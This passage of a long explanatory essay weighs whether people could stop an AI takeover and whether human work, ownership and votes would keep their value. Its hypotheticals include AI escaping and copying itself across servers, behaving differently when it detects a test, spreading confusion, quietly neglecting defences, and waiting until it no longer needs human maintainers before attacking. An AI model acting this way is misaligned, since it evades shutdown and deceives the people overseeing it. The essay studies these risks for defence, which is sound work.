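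| Robots and factories | Machines that can maintain and replace the computers AI runs on | About 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, nearly all doing narrow tasks | Very large, unless people build the robots themselves |

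## Whether people could stop a takeover once it began

AI systems that broke into the networks they needed would still have to keep control of them while the owners fought back. People could lose the first few days of such a struggle and still win, but only if they noticed the takeover, agreed on what was happening, had some way to switch the systems off, and accepted the damage this would do. The arithmetic that makes a ten-step takeover story unlikely also applies to the defenders. If people had an 80% chance of managing each step once they had managed the ones before it, their chance of managing all four would be about 41%.

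### Warning signs

Karnofsky guesses that we would see some warning signs, but he doubts that they would let people stop a takeover early. On Cold Takes, he points out that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, yet people go from peace to fighting very quickly. In August 1978, for example, after months of protests in Iran, the CIA judged that the country was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation, but the shah fled five months later.

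Karnofsky also expected scattered cases of AI systems causing trouble, none of which would make the world stop using AI. He has been right so far. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI companies kept building stronger models. That was defensible because there was no sign that the agents were seeking power. But a real takeover might also look like one more security incident until very late.

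AI developers have an advantage over the shah, because they can record nearly everything their models write. Investigators used such records to work out what hundreds of agents had done to Hugging Face. However, Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that models change their behaviour to suit the evaluator when they notice a test. Records of those tests are a poor guide to what a model would do when it doesn't detect one.

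An AI might also reveal itself by acting too early. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a human-level AI can't be sure a successor would share its goals, decides that building one is too risky, and escapes instead. Alarmed employees then tell the public. An escape like that would be a much clearer warning than a hacked website.

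Even a clear warning helps only if people can react faster than AI improves. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If that took four months, and governments needed a year to agree on a limit and enforce it, they would have to start eight months before the rapid improvement began. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in Toronto. He wants developers to stop training bigger models now, and to develop ways to slow down before anyone needs them.

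### Who is attacking?

Officials who notice an attack may still not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about this, "Robot Insurgency", which the RAND Corporation ran four times in 2025. Fifty people, in groups of 11 to 14, played the committee of top officials that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, some very senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

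The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

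The players wanted different responses depending on the culprit. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about the culprit might rule out the right response later.

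Waiting to be certain that a takeover had begun could make it harder to stop. If the number of computers an AI controlled doubled every day, it would control 128 times as many after a week's delay.

Smith and colleagues report that when players were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. The players also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacenters that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A government acting quickly against the wrong enemy may therefore be a greater danger than one failing to act.

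Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but this is weak evidence about real life because the designers had decided that the AI would already be everywhere by the second round. The players' practical complaints are more informative. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, how to shut down only those, or whether the government could do it at all, since private companies own the machines and foreign companies make many of them. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks they needed to organise a response.

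The players could at least trust their briefings. Christiano's argument in Toronto was about a public with no source it could trust, facing an AI that could "create confusion about what is happening". Egypt's government cut off the internet in 2011 to hold on to power, and Myanmar's army did so in 2021 while seizing power. People who heard that their president was closing datacenters to stop a rogue machine would therefore have some reason to suspect a coup, and the AI could exploit that suspicion. A company that had lost control of its model would also be tempted to blame hackers.

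The AI wouldn't need to convince anyone that it was innocent if the engineers, judges and officers whose help the government needed waited to see who was right. Getting them to wait may be easier than changing people's minds, which is the kind of persuasion researchers have tested. But confusion matters most when a response needs many people's consent, and much less when one operator can cut the power to one building. Governments could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand who is allowed to do that. Players in all four runs also thought it would help to set up a private channel to the Chinese government before any crisis.

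### Switching it off

Turning the AI off, which is many people's first thought, might be hard. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that today's models already run in several datacenters, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it had access to.

Copies of a leading model need powerful, specialised chips, which limits where they could hide, but they might not need many. If people had switched off 99% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025, the remaining 1% could still have supported about 2.3 million digital workers, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

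Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered how to counter an AI that had already spread around the world and threatened the survival of the US government. He looked at three measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and found none of them reliable.

The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land would take

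150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Much of the equipment might survive even then, because a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, and large datacenters may be especially well shielded. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and it would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States could try to disable the system that routes traffic between networks, but many companies share control of it, most of them probably outside the country. It would have a better chance with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. With those servers down, most lookups would fail after a day. But the names exist for people's convenience, and a capable AI could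 manage without them. Physically cutting every connection would take too long to be useful, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, without the internet to organise the work.

The last option is to use AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. The second kind might have to be as independent as the rogue AI to beat it, and people might then lose control of it too. Its advantage is that it could use whole datacenters, while the rogue AI might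 have to steal computing power from many scattered devices.

Vermeer concludes that prevention is essential and that countries should plan together before a crisis. This is sensible, but his pessimism applies to last resorts. He leaves out local steps such as cutting power to particular datacenters, which people would naturally try first. If they acted while the AI was still in a few places, they would have much better options than those he studied.

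### Being willing to pay

Early action is cheaper but harder to justify, because there is less evidence that the threat is real. If acting is sure to work, a government that cared only about expected losses would act whenever

chance that the threat is real > cost of acting ÷ loss if it is real and nobody acts

If closing the suspect datacenters would cost $100 billion, and a takeover would be as bad as losing $100 trillion, then a 0.1% chance of a takeover would be enough to justify closing them. But few politicians would act on a 0.1% chance, because the cost would be certain and visible, and if the closure worked, many people would conclude that there had never been a threat.

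False alarms make a takeover harder to stop. If a warning system went off by mistake once a month and a real attempt came once in ten years, only one alarm in 121 would be real. After a few needless shutdowns, people would probably stop ordering them. The players in RAND's exercise were already worried about side effects and wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

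International rivalry makes stopping even harder. Christiano thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. If the United States stopped, the adversary could continue alone. Patel reports that Christiano therefore wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

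### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin's July 2025 response to *AI 2027* made the strongest case that people could defend themselves. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with his own answers in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin's main complaint is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet it also has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and if technology advanced that fast, defenders should get some of the benefit. He applies this to the biological attack at the end of the story. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

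4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Cutting transmission 18-fold would be just about enough to stop it spreading.

Buterin adds that even imperfect defences would deter an AI that was already powerful, because it would have a lot to lose. If it expected to get 80% of what it wanted by staying peaceful, and nothing if an attack failed, it would gain by attacking only if the attack was more than 80% likely to succeed. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected people to replace it next month would have little to lose by attacking.

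Buterin expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find a program's flaws before releasing it. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream expert view, and AISI's 2026 results show how quickly AI has improved at hacking. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI advisers that are loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them.

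These defences work only if the hostile AI does not already control everyone who would build and run them. Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous to race to build one dominant AI, even a well-meaning one.

Kokotajlo agrees with him about that, and agrees that defenders would have a better chance if superintelligence came later. But he expects the leading AI company to have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business before any attack. The second-best AI would probably be misaligned too, because its makers had raced just as hard. The hostile AI would then be developing the defences, and it could quietly neglect those that would work. Surviving the first attack wouldn't be enough either. Even if France had unhackable power stations, it would still face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

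Tom Davidson, the critic of gradual disempowerment, replied that people might notice the neglect. A company's staff could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and compare them with a list from human experts. Kokotajlo thought suspicious employees would fail to convince enough of their colleagues, but accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI.

Davidson also suggested paying AI systems to inform on each other, since people can use courts to back their promises. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, doubted that people would offer enough. Even if giving AI systems a large share of all future resources would keep people safe, he put the chance that people would offer it below 50%.

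Much of this dispute depends on how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose, but would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be fine, because an attacker would also need years to build things in the physical world. If AI made a decade of progress in six months, as Christiano thinks possible, a three-month gap would equal about five years of progress at the old pace. Buterin's case is therefore strong if progress stays gradual and several developers keep up with each other, but weak if there is a fast intelligence explosion.

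### Power stations, chips and repair crews

People have another advantage even without a rival AI, because AI runs on electricity that people supply and on chips that people make and repair. Vermeer's paper sets this advantage aside by assuming an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do today. Even a superintelligence would need power, because it would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*

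Cutting off electricity is the quickest way to use this advantage. A grid operator can disconnect a datacenter at once, and the backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. Refusing to supply new chips would work far more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Even if every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the faulty chips, half would still work after seven years, though cooling and other equipment might fail sooner.

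To use this leverage, people would have to know about the takeover and agree to act. The shutdown would also hurt them, since hospitals and banks rely on datacenters too. AI systems might also rule while still depending on people to keep the machines running. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed almost 300 million people in India, even though they relied on Indian clerks, soldiers and railway workers for nearly everything. But mass refusals to cooperate later helped to end British rule.

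An AI could depend on people for years, since building enough robots to replace human workers would take about eight years even at a wartime pace. During that time, it would have a strong reason not to attack the people who kept it running, but it could wait until it no longer needed them.

Waiting is risky for the AI, though. If people had a 10% chance each year of discovering its plans, it would have a 43% chance of staying hidden for eight years. At 30% a year, that would fall to 6%. Developers also replace their models often, so the AI would have to count on its successors to carry out its plans. The power people still hold over the AI would therefore mostly delay a takeover, and the delay would be much more useful if they spent it looking hard for signs of a plot. An AI that expected to be discovered might attack before it was ready, when people would have the best chance of stopping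 it.

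## Whether human work would lose its economic value

Grid operators and repair crews have leverage over AI because it can't do their jobs. Gradual disempowerment would begin as people in most other jobs lost this leverage. Economists can track the loss through the *labour share*, the part of national income that people earn from work.

### Comparative advantage and horses

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

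Suppose an AI model can write 20 reports or 10 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can write one of either. In the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the AI could write two reports, but the person could write only one. Both can therefore gain if the person writes lesson plans and trades them for reports written by the AI.

However, the AI can produce a report for 50 cents and a lesson plan for $1, so nobody has to pay a person more than that. The person earns $1 an hour instead of 50 cents by specialising in lesson plans. People can use comparative advantage to choose the better-paid job, but the wage may still be too low to cover their rent.

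Optimists answer that AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesson plans. If every copy is busy with medical research worth $500 an hour, taking one away for six minutes to write a lesson plan costs $50, so a person could charge almost that much for the plan. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument in which people are to AI as ants are to us, and might still have something to trade. The argument works only while computing power is scarce. If companies can add more copies for $10 an hour, they will use AI for both the research and the lesson plans.

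People's skills could also decline. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests that people competing with AI might put less effort into learning and would have fewer successful people to learn from. Replacing them with machines might then take fewer physical resources, even in work where they had a comparative advantage.

Horses show how work can lose its economic value. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which were needed to haul goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Lorries and tractors then replaced them, and the number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something, but most of their work was worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling.

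The comparison with horses fails in several ways. Unlike horses, people can retrain, own property and vote. If their wages fell, they could live on property or public support, provided they kept their rights to it. But property and votes protect people's incomes, not the value of their work. Few customers cared whether a horse delivered their coal, but people often want to deal with other people, and that might protect the value of human work.

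### A ceiling on wages

The lesson-plan example follows a general rule. Once AI can do a task as well as a person, competition keeps the wage for that task from staying above the cost of having AI do it:

highest hourly wage = computing needed for an hour's worth of the work × price of computing

Suppose an AI needs ten hours on one chip to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour, and the chip rents for $3 an hour. The ceiling on a bookkeeper's hourly wage is then $30, so a company has no reason to replace one who earns $25. The table shows how the ceiling changes if the price of computing falls by 30% a year, with and without better software that halves the computing needed each year.

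| Years from now | Ceiling if only the price of computing falls | Ceiling if software improves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 1 | $21.00 | $10.50 |
| 2 | $14.70 | $3.68 |
| 3 | $10.29 | $1.29 |
| 5 | $5.04 | $0.16 |

After one year, the bookkeeper has to take a pay cut or lose the job. If they need $12 an hour to live on, they have to leave bookkeeping within three years, or within one year if the software improves too.

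The ceiling applies only to tasks that AI can do completely. If someone has to check the AI's work, the company must pay the checker as well. The ceiling also limits only the pay for bookkeeping, not what a former bookkeeper can earn in another job. Wages in general collapse only if other jobs have low ceilings too, or if so many people move into them that wages there fall.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

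In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model whether human work would lose its value across a whole economy. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can. Their model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As technology improves, machines can do more of these tasks. The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

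| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year machines become able to do 1% of the tasks still left to people | Grow about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

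With the parameter values Korinek and Suh use, wages collapse to about 64% below their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year.

Wages collapse before machines can do everything because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. Workers in that economy would have had little warning from their pay, much as railways increased the demand for horses before motor vehicles replaced them.

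Whether human work keeps its value depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. New machines and buildings make the remaining human work more productive, which raises wages. Workers therefore benefit when automation is slow and investment is plentiful. Scarce resources make it harder for investment to keep wages rising. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

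### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks where the economy ends up in the long run. The paper's two main assumptions are that AI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo then separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, and live performance is probably supplementary. If people alone produced energy while computers multiplied everything else, energy would hold back growth, and its price would rise until automating its production became profitable. The same would happen to every other bottleneck. Some supplementary work may stay with people, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

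In this model, the price of computing doesn't fall to zero, because there is always something useful to do with more of it. Wages therefore don't fall to zero either. They settle at or below the value of the computing that would replace the worker, and stay there while the economy grows. So the labour share shrinks:

highest possible labour share = human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

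Human computing here means the amount needed to replicate everyone's work. If machines have nine times as much, the labour share can't exceed 10%.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far off that is. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, the low end of the estimates Restrepo cites, 8 billion people have a combined computing power of 8×10²⁴. The 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 provide about 1.6×10²². Machines would need 4,500 times that much to reach the threshold, which would take about nine years at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. With the highest brain estimate, 10¹⁸, it would take 16. Growth that fast may not last, but language models also use far less computing power than these estimates give for a brain, so the threshold could be much lower.

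Restrepo is more optimistic about pay than Korinek and Suh, and argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as people used to, and earn their old wages. But this assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and machines, and AI companies would bid for them too. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case, but expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm to wages. Since workers already depend on all three, I think it is safer to rely on Korinek and Suh's warning about wages.

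In both models, the labour share (the share of income that goes to workers) falls to zero if AI can do everything and computing power or other capital keeps growing. Both assume competitive markets, in which nothing stops companies from using the cheaper option. Gradual disempowerment requires only this fall in the labour share, and doesn't require anyone to be poor. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI it would hardly be affected.

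### Work that only people can do

People who expect human work to keep its economic value argue first that AI will not do everything. If even a few essential tasks stay with people, those tasks can become very valuable.

Automating most of a job can increase or reduce demand for the people who do it. Suppose 100 lawyers each spend ten days on a case, and an AI takes over nine days of that work. Each lawyer can now handle ten times as many cases. If cheaper legal help brings in 20 times as many clients, there is work for 200 lawyers. If it only doubles the number of clients, there is work for 20.

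Korinek and Suh's equations show how much could depend on the last few tasks. The table gives the long-run results if automation stops for good at different points, using their values for everything else.

| Tasks that only people can do | Labour share | Wages compared with the start | Capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 10 times | 19 times |
| 1% | 48% | 800 times | 1,900 times |
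| None | Falls towards zero | About a third | Grows without limit |

The 800 is not a realistic figure, because the economy would run short of land or energy long before it had 1,900 times as much capital. Wages could also collapse for years while investment caught up. But the jump between the last two rows is a real consequence of assuming that other goods are a poor substitute for the human tasks. With Restrepo's supplementary work, people could do without the human tasks if those tasks became expensive. So the number of tasks left to people matters less than whether the rest of the economy needs those tasks.

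Human contact is the most popular candidate for work that would keep its economic value. Restrepo thinks AI may be able to provide it too, and asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if you could have a system that matched the world's best, knew you perfectly and never got tired. That argument works if you want to feel better, but not if you want another person to care about you, since no amount of computing can supply that. People still watch human chess players, although programs have been better for decades. But few players earn a good living from chess, and a market for human contact could work the same way.

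Societies could also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything. But in their simulation, holding back automation to protect wages gives up little output at first, but eventually almost all of what the economy could have produced. Human judges would also be hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer.

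I find the bottleneck argument convincing for the next few years, when AI will still do some things badly. But bottlenecks would protect the value of human work permanently only if there were at least one essential task that AI never learned, and nobody has identified one with much confidence.

### What the job figures show

So far, AI seems to have affected who gets hired more than how many people have jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, using payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group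 was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers' losses came mainly from reduced hiring and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly helps workers, employment was flat or rising. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on skills learned by practice. This fits the idea of a bottleneck, but if companies stop hiring beginners, fewer people will get the practice that makes experienced workers valuable.

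Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving or losing their jobs, and companies that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as others. However, in a spring 2026 survey of about 7,000 French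 companies, Genre and Parpais found that companies expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

Canada is the main counterexample. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For people aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Hiring in coding jobs did fall from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when companies may have hired too many people.

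The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one and includes many students in casual work, which might hide a problem among new graduates. The Bank of Canada also found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, though its comparison starts in 2019, before the current kind of AI.

The share of output paid to workers (the labour share) has fallen, but not mainly because of AI. In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received about 54% of the value of what businesses outside farming produced, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. It was about 63% in 2000, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared. Economists blame some mix of globalisation, earlier automation, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, so AI's effect would be hard to distinguish unless it made the share fall much more sharply.

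These figures are evidence against the idea that today's AI has already made human work much less valuable. We can't infer much from them about an economy in which AI could do every job, because no such economy has existed.

### When AI could do all the work

In November 2026, Ege Erdil told Patel's podcast that he thought full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Korinek and Suh took their two AGI scenarios from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043.

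Such forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The survey is also old, and AI has since advanced faster than many researchers expected.

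Companies may also not automate all work as soon as AI can do it. Restrepo describes two ways the change could go. If computing power is the main limit, companies automate work gradually as they get more chips, and people have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful and software is the main limit, companies can automate a job as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose jobs are still safe might then earn unusually high pay until AI learns their last task and their wages suddenly drop. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages could fall well before full automation, so workers can't assume they are safe until Erdil's date of 2040.

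### Signs that the claim is coming true

Several regular statistics would help to show whether human work is losing its value.

| Series | Recent figure | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap in exposed jobs | 19% for Americans aged 22 to 25, no comparable gap for experienced workers | The gap spreads to experienced workers and then to less exposed jobs |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Little effect on base pay in the American data | Pay falls along with the cost of having AI do the same work |
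| Share of adults in work | 60.5% in Canada in November 2026 | It falls for years while output grows quickly |
| Labour share | About 54% in American business in late 2025 | It falls by several points within a few years, in many countries |

The Canadian figure comes from Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026), which also shows unemployment falling to 6.4%. Employment alone is a poor guide to the value of human work, because people who can't afford to stop working may accept much lower pay. The pay of people who lose jobs to AI and then find new ones would be more informative. If they soon earn as much as before, new work is replacing the old, but if each move leaves them worse off, the ceilings on their pay are getting lower.

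Pay in jobs exposed to AI is the most direct test of the wage ceiling, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month. The claim would look much weaker if AI came to do most computer work and labour's share of income held steady for a decade. Rising wages over a shorter period would be less reassuring, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages rise fastest just before they collapse.

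## Whether ownership and votes would keep people in control

If wages collapsed, people would still have property and votes, which horses did not have when engines replaced them. A shareholder in a chip factory gets part of its profits whether people or machines do the work, and an unemployed citizen's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. The dispute is over whether these rights would still give people any power once nobody needed their work.

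### Would money matter more than ever?

Money doesn't reliably buy excellent work today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and gave it more money for most of its history, but SpaceX got far ahead. Outstanding engineers are rare, hard to recognise, and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. If AI could do every job, a rich person could rent more copies of the best AI engineer. Wealth would buy results more reliably than ever, and people without wealth would have lost the usual way of getting it, which is to work.

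One view is that whoever owns the capital (machines, buildings, software and the money invested in them) stays in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI systems could invest for them as fund managers do now. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own things, since a company can give its AI complete freedom in how it makes money and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

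Most people own very little, though. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Poorer people who do have some often have it in a house, which would be of little use in an economy of robots and datacenters. If all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

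Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to keep widening, because some people save more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 7% a year. If one spends three percentage points of that and the other spends nothing, the thrifty family will be 17 times as rich after a century. At present, wages limit this process because extra machines make workers more valuable and lower the return on further machines, but that stops once machines can replace the workers. They conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes that conclusion and the premise that labour's share of income would fall to zero.

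All of this concerns how wealth would be split among humans. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks Trammell and Patel assume away the main problem. They take for granted that people would keep owning nearly all the capital and that very capable AI systems would respect human property rights indefinitely.

### What happened to the landowners

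The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in May 2024 that people would lose control even if they started out owning everything and the rule of law held. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, a comparison Barnett also made when asking whether losing influence would be so bad. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, in many countries without any violence.

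Millidge thinks landowners lost ground partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Most of the growth went to new companies, many of which began with a small loan and never needed much outside money. The landowners could in theory have bought a share of everything, but nobody can do that in practice, even now, because most savers have no way to invest in start-ups. Trammell and Patel report that private companies hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

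He also argues that some value always leaks to newcomers, since investors can't know exactly what a new opportunity is worth. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, then

share left after *n* rounds = 0.99ⁿ

and they are down to half after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that newcomers in real economies take more than half of the gains. If the owners' share halved in every round, they would have about 3% after five. Faster growth shortens the rounds, so the people who get rich quickest in absolute terms could also lose influence quickest.

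The comparison is imperfect because the factory owners who displaced the aristocrats were people with a legal right to keep what they earned, which AI systems currently lack. A duke whose steward was a brilliant and loyal investor would probably have made a lot of money from the railways. Millidge himself sees little direct economic reason to build AI agents that are independent of human wishes. He expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks people might live in great luxury while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

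### When AI-controlled wealth would overtake

Suppose AI systems control a share *s* of the world's wealth and use it for purposes of their own, and that this wealth grows faster than the rest by *d* a year. The ratio of AI-controlled wealth to everything else starts at *s*/(1 − *s*) and grows at the rate *d*. The two are equal when the ratio reaches 1, so

years until AI systems control half = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) ÷ *d*

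| Starting share | Gap of 2 percentage points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 345 years | 69 years | 23 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 46 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 110 years | 22 years | 7 years |

The gap in growth rates matters more than the starting share. With a gap of 10 percentage points, cutting the starting share from 1% to 0.1% gives people only 23 more years.

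AI systems' wealth could grow faster than people's even if people had investment advisers as good as any AI, because people have to spend some of their returns on living, while an AI system could reinvest nearly everything. If capital earned 30% a year and people spent a third of their returns, their wealth would grow 20% a year and the AI system's nearly 30%. Frugal people's wealth would outgrow extravagant people's for the same reason, which is why Trammell and Patel expect a few families to get further and further ahead of the rest.

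But if *s* is zero, AI systems never catch up, however large the gap is. An AI that manages a trillion dollars for owners who can redirect or withdraw the money doesn't control any wealth in this sense. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on there being some wealth that no human directs. Such wealth could arise through management, law or theft.

### Wealth that no human directs

Owners can lose control to managers without losing their shares. Millidge thinks investors already have little say beyond stopping the worst abuses, because managers know far more about the business and care about it more than someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies. AI managers would widen that difference, because they would work faster than any shareholder and in industries that few shareholders understand.

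*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how owners could end up with nothing even though nobody takes their property. In its economic model, people own all the companies and all the electricity. Machines running copies of the same software produce consumer goods and more machines. The software determines how much of the output goes into new machines. If a small error makes some machines put slightly too much into building more of their own kind, those machines multiply faster.

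If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for faulty machines, which would gradually disappear. Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers must judge from even slightly unreliable signs of performance. As an error gets smaller, the market's penalty for it shrinks much faster than the advantage it brings. For example, if an error of size *x* brought an advantage of *x* and a penalty of *x*², a 1% error would bring an advantage 100 times as large as the penalty. Small errors then build up, and in the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and people have nothing to consume.

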